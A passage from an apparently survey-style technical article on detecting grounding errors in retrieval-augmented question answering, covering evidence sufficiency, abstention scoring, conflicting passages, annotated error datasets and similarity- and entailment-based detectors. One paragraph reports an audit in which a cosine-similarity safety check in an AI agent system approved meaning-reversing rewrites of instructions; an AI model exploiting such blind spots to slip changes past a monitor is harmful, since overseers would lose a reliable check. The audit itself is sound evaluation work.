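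The ruling on Paris is strict, since most people would answer "France" without hesitation. The definition is also awkward for questions with false premises. "When did Brightwell buy Harlow?" is such a question, and no date could plausibly answer it. The Harlow passage therefore counts as insufficient, even though it contains everything needed to correct the user. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their experiments.

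To find a way to apply the definition automatically, they labelled 115 pairs of queries and evidence by hand and compared several methods with their labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and with 87.0% without the example. Simply searching the evidence for the correct answer matched 80.9%, but this requires knowing the answer. With only 115 pairs, the 93.0% could easily be off by several points.

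They then used the Gemini labels to sort the questions in three public datasets. In their sample from Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of questions. The models they tested, which are now old, still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned enough to fill a gap in the evidence.

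Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. In the Minecraft test described earlier, retrieval made abstention more common, but those figures cover only questions that the collection could not answer. The figures from Joren and colleagues seem to cover all questions, including many that retrieval made answerable, so part of the fall is what a developer would want.

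A system that always declined when the evidence was insufficient would withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence. The system declined when the predicted risk was high. This raised accuracy among the questions answered by up to 2–10% compared with using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset, though the sufficiency label gave no improvement for one small model on Musique.

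### Questions with known gaps

Testers who control the document collection don't have to judge case by case whether the evidence is sufficient. Do Rosario and colleagues collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded the same documents into each of the three commercial products they tested. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and they kept these questions as "knowledge-gap canaries". A product should decline to answer a canary, and any answer it gives must come from somewhere other than the evidence.

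CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 9 of its 54 canary trials, compared with 12 for OpenAI's and 53 for Google's. It shouldn't get credit for coming lowest, since the gap between it and OpenAI's is only one question out of 18. However, because of a configuration problem, it never received the instruction to decline that the other two had. The gap between Google's product and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

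Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this difference. Across all 1,000 questions, each product was right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time when it gave an answer. Google's had the highest overall accuracy, 96.8%, because it almost never declined to answer.

Do Rosario and colleagues therefore used a score that discourages guessing. A correct answer gets 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining gets 0. If a system is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), so answering is better than declining only if p is above 0.8. OpenAI's product scored highest with 0.862, followed by Google's with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.767.

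In the logs, attached sources are also a poor sign that the evidence was sufficient. Outside the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and cited sources for 98% of them. Google's product gave 70, all with retrieved text.

The study by do Rosario and colleagues covers short questions about public facts, where a model's memory is often good. They expect that a product that never declines to answer would invent answers about private documents. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

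### Is a true but unsupported statement an error?

Do Rosario and colleagues deduct 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a true one. Several of the schemes above are similarly strict. Yu and colleagues argue that the rule lets someone who has only the retrieved documents check every claim, as an auditor needs to do. Jacovi and colleagues instruct models to ignore outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document.

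Joren and colleagues take a more permissive view, in which the ideal system answers whenever the evidence and the model's own knowledge are sufficient together. In one example, a user asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages identify it as a video game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but don't connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series. Few users would want a system to decline to answer this question.

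Even strict schemes allow some outside knowledge. FACTS Grounding exempts sentences that need no source, such as greetings and opinions, and one of the judge prompts in its first version permitted world knowledge that is "truly trivial". The judge must then decide what counts as trivial, the same problem annotators had with green jackets and golf.

The three products together answered 74 canary trials and got 45 (61%) right, compared with at least 97% for answers overall. An unsupported answer was wrong about 13 times as often as a typical one. The ratio is rough because the sample is small and the trials repeat the same 18 questions, but it is a good reason not to let unsupported answers through on the chance that they are true.

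How true answers to canaries are scored can also change which product looks best. With a harsher penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, CustomGPT.ai's product scored 0.645 and Google's 0.588. If true answers to canaries had earned a point instead of losing nine, the scores would have been about 0.67 and 0.70, putting Google's ahead. With the main penalty of 4 points, the order is the same under both scoring rules.

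On balance, the strict label seems right for a detector, mainly because a detector that has only the evidence can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. For example, it can't check whether Finch & Co. advised Harlow. A developer can remove a claim labelled "baseless", mark it as general knowledge or look it up elsewhere.

### When passages conflict

Suppose the search returns a second passage that gives the price of Brightwell as £45 million. Nobody can accept both prices for one purchase, so the usual definition of support doesn't settle whether the answer "£40 million" is supported. A detector needs an extra rule to decide.

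| Rule | Verdict on "£40 million" |
|---|---|
| One supporting passage is enough | Supported |
| A contradiction outranks support | Contradicted |
| Conflicting evidence is insufficient | The model should have declined or reported the conflict |
| The answer must give every valid figure and no false one | Depends on which price is true |

In RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues use the second rule to check a claim against small chunks of the evidence. The judge then rereads all the evidence before giving a final label, because a conflict can disappear in context, for example if the £45 million includes Brightwell's debts. Joren and colleagues class contradictory evidence as insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction.

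An answer that reports the disagreement between sources avoids most of the difficulty. "One source puts the price at £40 million and another at £45 million" is a claim about the sources, and the evidence entails it. Such an answer is less helpful if one source is obviously unreliable, because it gives both prices equal standing.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests the rule about valid and false figures. Its dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 queries that are ambiguous because different people or things share a name. For example, one query is about Michael Jordan's year of birth. The right answer is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but a planted document gives 1998. On average, a query has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 1.70 are irrelevant or contain planted falsehoods. A response counts as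 correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted ones.

By this standard the three models in the study did badly. With all documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B was correct on 32.6% of queries, GPT-4o mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. Wang and colleagues then gave each document to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate for up to three rounds, and used another copy to combine their answers. This raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%, respectively. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

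These scores don't measure grounding errors. An answer of "1998" is faithful to the planted document, and an answer of "1963" alone is faithful but incomplete, yet both fail. RAMDocs tests whether a system can distinguish disagreements caused by ambiguity from those caused by a false source, and the text of the passages isn't always enough to do that.

Two further experiments with Llama suggest that counting passages is a poor way to decide which answer is supported. The first used 200 queries with two valid answers and no false documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, the score with all documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model dropping the valid answer with less support. In the other experiment, each of two valid answers had one document, and Wang and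 colleagues added one to three documents that promoted the same false answer. The score fell by 46%. A detector that treated the most common answer as the supported one would have the same weaknesses, and on the web several pages may copy one mistaken source.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, calculate how strongly the passages disagree before the model answers. A small language model reads each passage and divides a total weight of 1 between the candidate answers and "undecided". Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on £40 million, the other puts 0.8 on £45 million, and each leaves 0.2 undecided. Multiplying the weights gives four cases:

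- both passages undecided: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- support for £40 million only: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- support for £45 million only: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- direct conflict: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The classical Dempster–Shafer rule for combining such weights discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. That leaves only 0.11 undecided, as if the sources had nearly settled the question. Hossain and colleagues instead move some or all of the conflict into the undecided share, which rises to 0.68 if they move all of it. Depending on the result, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. Two irrelevant passages would also leave a large undecided share, but their conflict would be zero, so the calculation can distinguish sources that disagree from sources that lack the answer.

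Hossain and colleagues estimate that their method hallucinated in 34.8% of cases on the ambiguous questions in CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method that tries to detect and correct poor retrieval. The share of conflicts resolved rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. The weights come from Llama-3-8B, and if that small model misreads a passage, the misreading enters the calculation as evidence.

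## Error counts from annotated model answers

Researchers measure how often each kind of grounding error occurs by having people read real model answers and mark what the evidence does not support. The errors they find are natural errors, which a model made in answering, as opposed to inserted errors, which a researcher adds to a text on purpose. The counts depend heavily on who reads the answers, what they look for and which answers they read.

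### RAGTruth

RAGTruth, the dataset by Niu and colleagues, contains 17,790 answers. Six models each answered 2,965 prompts, which cover three tasks:

- Question answering: everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages.
- Business descriptions: an overview of a restaurant or bar, based on structured data from Yelp and up to three customer reviews.
- News summaries: a summary of one article.

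Only the question-answering task resembles a typical retrieval system, but in all three the model has to work from supplied text. Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. They gave each span one of four labels:

| Label | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
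| Subtle conflict | The law excludes "disparaging" trademarks | The law excludes "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

"Conflict" here means the evidence contradicts the claim. The line between evident and subtle is not very clear. One example of subtle baseless information is a happy hour "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", based on a review that only called the happy hour amazing, which most readers would probably consider a plain invention.

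The annotators found at least one error in 43% of the answers and marked 14,289 spans in total. These are the shares of answers with an error:

| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
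| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |

All six models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The patterns across tasks may be a better guide. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. Longer answers contained more errors, and in question answering and summarization the errors tended to come near the end.

Some of the rates also depend on the labelling rules. In GPT-4's business descriptions, 59% of the marked spans fall under the rule against reading an empty data field as "no". In question answering, 29% of the marked spans carry the extra tag for statements that may well be true.

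Error rates look very different when counted by word rather than by answer. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several datasets in which people marked the spans containing errors. Annotators marked on average only 3% to 4% of the words in RAGTruth's test answers, compared with 47% in an older set of machine-written summaries. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in annotation guidelines and in the models that wrote the answers probably explain much of this variation.

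### Relabelling the same answers

Later annotators found many errors that the original ones had missed. For RAGTruth++, the company Blue Guardrails had two people independently reread 408 of the answers to questions and news prompts. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about 0.2 to 2.1 per answer.

Multiplying all RAGTruth counts by ten would overstate the errors, because the 408 answers started with unusually few marked spans. Across the whole dataset, answers to these two kinds of prompt average 0.43 marked spans. Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger set, 2,675 test answers from all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. The number of spans roughly tripled, and the number of answers with an error rose by a factor of 1.68. The new labels include at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. If few answers went from having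 an error to having none, these figures imply that the share of answers with an error rose from a bit over a third to about 60%.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by kind:

| Kind | Added spans | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (38.6%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" for joining a terrorist group |
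| Numeric or logic inconsistency | 900 (25.4%) | 100 people fell ill, including 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (17.5%) | To sue for defamation, a fraternity would need to establish damages | The fraternity cannot demonstrate financial harm |
| Prior knowledge interference | 286 (8.1%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10.3%) | | |

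Prior knowledge interference is a cause, while the other named kinds describe the form of the error. "John Doe" is the usual American placeholder name, so the model probably produced it because of its training, but a reader of the answer can see only that the name is wrong. Trained knowledge could also produce a wrong number or an unsupported generalization, so the 8.1% is a weak estimate of how often it interferes.

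When a detector flags a real error that the annotators missed, the flag counts as a false positive, so precision measured against the original RAGTruth labels is probably too low. Detectors that find more of these unmarked errors lose more precision.

### The auditor's influence on the new labels

For RAGTruth-Enhance, a language model first checked the original labels. Its judgments differed from those labels on 1,546 answers, about 58% of the set. Two authors then reviewed each of those answers independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They left the labels on the other 1,129 answers unchanged.

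This procedure can't find errors that both the original annotators and the auditor missed. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the unreviewed answers and found more than 98% of the labels correct, so at most one was wrong. With a sample that small, around 5% of the unreviewed answers could still have wrong labels. If the auditor is bad at noticing some kind of error, such as a lost condition, the new counts will also understate it.

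The reviewers may also have deferred to the auditor. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of answers the auditor flagged and as the number whose final labels differ from the original ones. If both figures are correct, the reviewers changed the original labels in some way on every flagged answer.

Language models often flag supported text as hallucinated. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label newer models' answers to RAGTruth prompts. In a manual check, most of Qwen's mistakes were false alarms, and clear misses were rare.

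Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, report an even larger share of false alarms. They had GPT-4.1 mini check claims written by GPT-5.4 against medical guidelines, then audited all 606 flags by hand. Only 284 flags (47%) were true hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by GPT-4.1 mini, and the remaining 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

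Each run of their pipeline caught only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The RAGTruth-Enhance auditor had a different task, so these rates don't apply directly to it, but they are a reason to doubt that one pass by a language model finds nearly all errors.

It seems safe to conclude that RAGTruth's original labels miss many errors. RAGTruth++ supports this, and mistakes such as "100 passengers and 5 crew" are hard to dispute once someone points them out. The breakdown by kind is much less certain because the largest category, unsupported generalization, includes borderline cases like "a common route", which a reviewer might be more willing to mark as errors after seeing the auditor's flag.

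### Wrong answers traced to a pipeline stage

Leung and colleagues started with wrong answers and traced their causes. Their pipeline answered 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked 832 (27%) as wrong.

A classifier called RAGEC then assigned each wrong answer to a stage of the pipeline. If the answering model had received enough of the relevant chunks, RAGEC blamed generation, the stage at which the model writes the answer. Otherwise it checked whether the reranker had dropped relevant chunks. If not, it asked a language model whether the relevant chunks contained the key concepts of the query. It blamed chunking if the concepts were missing and retrieval if they were present. The results were:

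- chunking: 239 answers
- retrieval: 262
- reranking: 59
- generation: 272

Finally, RAGEC asked a language model ten times for the type of error and kept the most frequent reply. These are the types for the generation stage:

| Type | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Asked for two defendants' sentences, the model gives one sentence and the other defendant's right to appeal | 178 |
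| Fabricated content | The model invents a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been healthy | 34 |
| Incomplete answer | The model lists a company's profits but does not explain what its dividend showed | 17 |
| Numerical error | The model adds two figures and reports a $50 million cut in debts instead of $30 million | 16 |
| Contextual misalignment | Asked about the facts of a crime, the model gives the sentence | 14 |
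| Abstention failure | The model answers that a company raised no funds, although the documents don't cover this | 6 |
| Parametric overreliance | The model calculates a company's liabilities from general financial knowledge when it should decline | 4 |
| Chronological inconsistency | The model treats December 2021 as earlier than October 2021 | 3 |

These counts are rough. For the 377 answers that people also labelled, RAGEC's labels matched the human labels 57.8% of the time for stage and 40.3% for type. RAGEC assigned 122 of these answers to the generation stage, but the human annotators agreed on only 62 of them. Roughly half of the 272 generation errors might therefore belong to an earlier stage.

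RAGEC's consistency is not much help in deciding which labels to trust. It gave the same type all ten times for 388 of the 832 answers, yet its overall accuracy on types was low. RAGEC's first choice was misinterpretation about five times as often as fabrication, but the ratio falls to about three to one when its second choices are included (220 answers to 71).

Leung and colleagues then split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the answering model. The number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but the number RAGEC classified as generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Fabrications increased from 34 to 53. Better evidence corrected many answers but did not noticeably improve how the model used it.

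### Why fabrication looks rare in one study and common in the other

Leung and colleagues conclude that fabricated content, "often referred to as hallucination", is relatively rare in retrieval systems. This seems to conflict with RAGTruth, where baseless information is the most common kind of error, but the findings can both be right because the studies count different things.

RAGEC covers only wrong answers. The earlier example answer said that Harlow bought Brightwell for £40 million to gain its patents. If the user had asked only about the price, this answer would probably count as correct and RAGEC would exclude it, but Niu and colleagues' annotators would mark the claim about the patents as baseless.

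RAGEC also classifies many unsupported statements as errors at an earlier stage. When asked on which stock exchange the company Retail Emporium trades, the model answered the New York Stock Exchange. The documents did not contain the answer, but some irrelevant chunks mentioned New York. Leung and colleagues give this as an example of a reranking error, because the reranker let those chunks through. Someone comparing the answer with the evidence would see only an unsupported claim.

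RAGEC's "fabricated content" is also much narrower than "grounding error", because misinterpretations, numerical errors and wrong time orders usually conflict with the evidence too. Excluding only the incomplete and off-topic answers leaves 241 of the 272 generation errors that could be grounding errors. RAGEC's kind of count is probably more useful to a developer deciding which component to repair. RAGTruth's kind is better for choosing or testing a detector, because the detector must also catch unsupported statements in otherwise correct answers.

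### Input that contradicts what the model knows

Neither of these datasets has a separate category for reversed relations. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) counts them in an experiment on whether models are less faithful to information that conflicts with their trained knowledge.

They began with facts about Czech and Slovak places, people and events, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. They made false versions by swapping in other real names or values of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models then turned 2,847 sets of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language related to Czech and Slovak. The prompt told them to use only the given facts. The experiment had no search step, so it tests only how models write up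 evidence they are given.

A language model, Kimi K3, judged the sentences. Separately, each writing model had classified each set of facts as true, false or fictional. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each error, according to Kimi K3, for facts that the writing model had classified as true or false:

| Error | Large models, "true" | Large models, "false" | Small models, "true" | Small models, "false" |
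|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Reversed relation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Wrong relation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Wrong entity or value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The large models here have over 100 billion parameters, and the small ones have a few billion at most. One small model reversed a fact from its input, which gave Ferdinand d'Este as the voice of the cartoon character Rákosníček. The model wrote that Rákosníček was the voice of Ferdinand d'Este.

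Classifying a fact as false seems to have had little effect on the large models' answers. The small models added unsupported details twice as often to facts they classified as false, but their classifications were right only 33% to 36% of the time, about the same as guessing. Facts that were actually false lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a five-point scale.

Individual models sometimes corrected the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct date but an unfaithful answer because it contradicts the input.

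The error counts depended heavily on the choice of judge. For large models writing up facts they considered false, DeepSeek V4 Pro found unsupported additions in 10.7% of outputs and Kimi K3 in 0.7%. For reversed relations, the figures were 1.8% and 0.8%. Kimi K3's scores agreed much better with human scores on a separate sample (0.71 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), so its low counts are more believable. However, Kochelka and colleagues warn that both judges' error categories are less stable than their overall scores, and they measured agreement only on the scores. The percentages for each kind of error are therefore still uncertain.

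### Counts for newer models

Human counts of grounding errors in answers from 2026 models are hard to find. Huang and Lane set out to combine every available dataset with human-marked spans, but their only source for questions about supplied passages was RAGTruth, which uses models from 2023.

Kochelka and colleagues tested recent open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but a language model did most of the labelling. The FACTS Grounding scores described earlier also come from language-model judges.

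The study by Masimov and colleagues has human-checked labels for GPT-5.4, but the model answered from memory, without any guideline text, so its mistakes are factual errors, not grounding errors. The 284 confirmed flags don't give an error rate because the same answers went through four versions of the checking system, and one mistake could be flagged several times.

### What annotators overlook

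People find more errors when they have a list of what to look for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten experts evaluated model answers to scholarly questions. At first, only one to three experts mentioned any specific type of hallucination. One noticed a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. When given a list of possible errors, five found invented citation details. RAGTruth's annotators had four broad labels but no such list, which may be one reason they missed so much.

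*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that RAGTruth has only one answer per model and prompt, although the models generate text with some randomness. A model that made an error might have answered the same prompt faithfully on another attempt. With about a thousand prompts per task, this hardly affects a model's average error rate, but the labels can't show which prompts reliably cause errors.

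Natural errors are useful mainly because they include mistakes nobody thought to look for, in roughly the proportions that users would see. Those proportions also mean that there are few examples of rare errors. If reversed relations were as rare in RAGTruth++ as in the large models' outputs above, its 408 answers would contain only two or three, and a detector could miss all of them and still get almost the same score.

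## Comparing answer and evidence with trained models

The detectors that need the least compute compare the answer with the evidence using models small enough to run in a fraction of a second. An embedding model can measure how similar the two texts are, an entailment model can estimate whether the answer follows from the evidence, and a token classifier can mark individual words of the answer as unsupported. Each model produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags a possible hallucination.

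### Embedding similarity

A retrieval system already has an embedding model for search, and the same model can check answers. It turns the answer and each retrieved passage into vectors, and the detector looks for the passage closest in direction to the answer. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, defines the score as

S = 1 − max over d of cos(φ(r), φ(d))

Here r is the answer, d is a passage and φ is the embedding model. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A high score means that even the closest passage is not very similar to the answer.

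This score barely changes when an answer swaps Harlow and Brightwell. The simplest embedding is a list of word counts. The table uses it to compare three answers with the evidence "Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £40 million". Each text has nine words, none repeated, so the cosine is the number of shared words divided by nine.

| Answer | Faithful? | Shared words | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
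| Brightwell bought Harlow in March 2021 for £40 million. | No | 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £14 million. | No | 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Harlow acquired Brightwell early in 2021, paying £40 million. | Yes | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The faithful answer looks the most suspicious, and the reversed one looks perfect.

Real embedding models are sensitive to word order, so the swap does move the vector a little. To see how much it would have to move, suppose the vector also has one feature for each company's role (buyer or bought), with weight w, where an ordinary word has weight 1. The reversed answer shares all nine words with the evidence but neither role, so its cosine is 9 / (9 + 2w²). The faithful paraphrase shares six words and both roles, which gives (6 + 2w²) / (9 + 2w²). With w = 0.5, the reversed answer still wins by 0.95 to 0.68. The paraphrase only comes out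 ahead if w is above 1.22, so that a role counts for more than a whole word. (A real model also places "bought" near "acquired", which makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet.)

Measurements on real embedding models show the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing that phrase to "may very well be available" produced a sentence whose cosine with the original was 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

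Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in an AI agent system that was supposed to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 changes that broke the meaning, and none scored below 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

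A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewrites had cosines in the same range. Frias also measured how often a broken rewrite looked more suspicious than a faithful one, a statistic called AUROC that is 0.5 for random guessing. For rewrites with altered quantities and units, it was 0.16 in one set of texts and 0.07 in another, so these rewrites usually looked less suspicious than the faithful ones.

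Better embedding models capture some of the difference. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two of nine configurations had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. But the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared, and a detector with one fixed threshold can't adjust for that. Frias also compared short instructions one to one, whereas a detector in a retrieval system compares an answer with a passage of perhaps a hundred words, so two swapped names probably affect the similarity score even less.

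### Entailment scoring

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and baseless claims. Because the model processes both texts together, it can in principle detect that the buyer in one is the seller in the other.

Sinha's version of the score splits the answer into sentences r₁, r₂ and so on, finds the best-supporting passage for each sentence, and keeps the result for the worst sentence:

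S = 1 − min over j of (max over d of P(d entails rⱼ))

Suppose the search returned the purchase and the Leeds plant as separate passages, and the answer has one correct sentence and one with the wrong year. The probabilities here are invented:

| Sentence in the answer | Purchase passage | Plant passage | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Harlow opened a plant in Leeds in 2020. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

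The worst sentence has a best probability of 0.04, so the answer scores 0.96 and any reasonable threshold would flag it.

Taking the best single passage can make a supported claim look unsupported when its evidence is spread across passages. "Harlow opened the plant the year after it bought Brightwell" follows from the two passages together, but neither entails it alone. The formula also ignores a passage that contradicts the claim if another supports it.

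Judging an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence penalizes long answers. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, a faithful ten-sentence answer has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Do entailment models follow roles or word overlap?

Early entailment models often ignored who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. MNLI, the standard training set of the time, encouraged this assumption, which gave the right label in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about "not".

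McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, half of which break the shortcut or a narrower form of it. They chose nouns that could plausibly take either role, because common sense is enough to reject a sentence like "The book read the student". They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best at the time. BERT did well on ordinary MNLI questions but scored 0% on swaps of subject and object. Given "The judge called the lawyer", it always accepted "The lawyer called the judge". A detector built on that model would have accepted "Brightwell bought Harlow".

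The test also covers conclusions that drop a condition. Given a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected the conclusion "The doctor resigned" 49% of the time and "The lawyer danced" 0% of the time.

The failures seem to have come mostly from the training data. Other experiments had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

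Newer entailment models can detect at least some swapped roles. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used software to convert sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, change the graphs, and turn them back into text. For example, swapping the participants in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". To filter out failed conversions, they kept an altered sentence only if a 2023 entailment model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. About 2,070 role swaps passed this filter. The model's recall is therefore above 0%, but its exact value is unknown because the filter would also have removed any good swap that the model missed.

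In Frias, an entailment model that replaced the cosine check had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of rewritten instructions but only 0.53 on a second, separately written set. The second set had just 40 rewrites, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Even so, a developer who tested the model only on the first set would have been far too optimistic.

### Setting the threshold to catch 95% of errors

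Sinha tested both kinds of score on answers from retrieval and similar tasks. The detector averaged three scores: the similarity score, the entailment score, and the share of content words in the answer that resemble no word in the evidence. (For a reversed relation this last score is zero, because every word of the answer is in the evidence.)

Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

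1. Choose α, the share of errors that it is acceptable to miss.
2. Score n answers that are known to contain errors, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position (n + 1) × α, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above it.

With 600 known errors and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 31st-lowest score. About 95% of future errors will score at least that high if they resemble the errors used to set the threshold. This guarantee does not cover false alarms, so a detector that flags every answer would satisfy it.

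| Test set | Source of the errors | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped answers between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote inaccurate biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models made natural errors | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers on request | 94.5% | 100% |

A swapped answer is easy to spot because it belongs to another question. On Natural Questions, the wrong answers scored an average of 0.49 and the faithful ones 0.11. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. Catching 95% of the HaluEval errors required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every faithful answer in the test. The RAGTruth figure is based on only 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%, and any rate in that range is poor.

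When Sinha relaxed the target to let the detector miss a fifth of the HaluEval errors, it still flagged 90% of the good answers.

Sinha concludes that similarity and entailment are not enough, and recommends either verification by reasoning or more specialized detection methods. The evidence for reasoning comes from GPT-4o mini, which flagged only 7% of the faithful HaluEval answers when asked whether each answer was faithful to its document. However, GPT-4o mini caught 67% of the errors, while the thresholds for the other methods were set to catch about 95%, and a detector that catches fewer errors usually raises fewer false alarms. To correct for this, Sinha estimated the embedding method's false-positive rate at 67% recall. It was still about 78%, so the difference in recall does not explain GPT-4o mini's lower false-positive rate.

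The conclusion seems too broad for entailment, though. Sinha tested a method modelled on HALT-RAG, a detector by Goswami and Kurra (2025) that feeds the outputs of two entailment models and some word-overlap measures into a small trained classifier. The method caught 93% of the errors but also flagged 57% of faithful answers. That false-alarm rate is too high for most products, but it is much better than 100%, and Sinha does not estimate what it would be at the judge's recall. The study also did not include MiniCheck or LettuceDetect, two small models trained specifically to find grounding errors.

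### MiniCheck and HHEM

The detector in *MiniCheck* (2024) is an entailment model with better training data. Its developers wanted it to check every fact in a sentence and to combine information from different parts of a document. One of their examples is a sentence claiming that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert disagreed about labor but agreed about weather. To find the error, a checker has to split the sentence into facts and read what both speakers said.

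Real errors of this kind are expensive to label, so the developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 manufacture them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the affected fact has lost its support, the new document becomes an example of evidence that doesn't support the claim.
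5. The developers pair both documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts. A claim that doesn't include the affected fact keeps its support.

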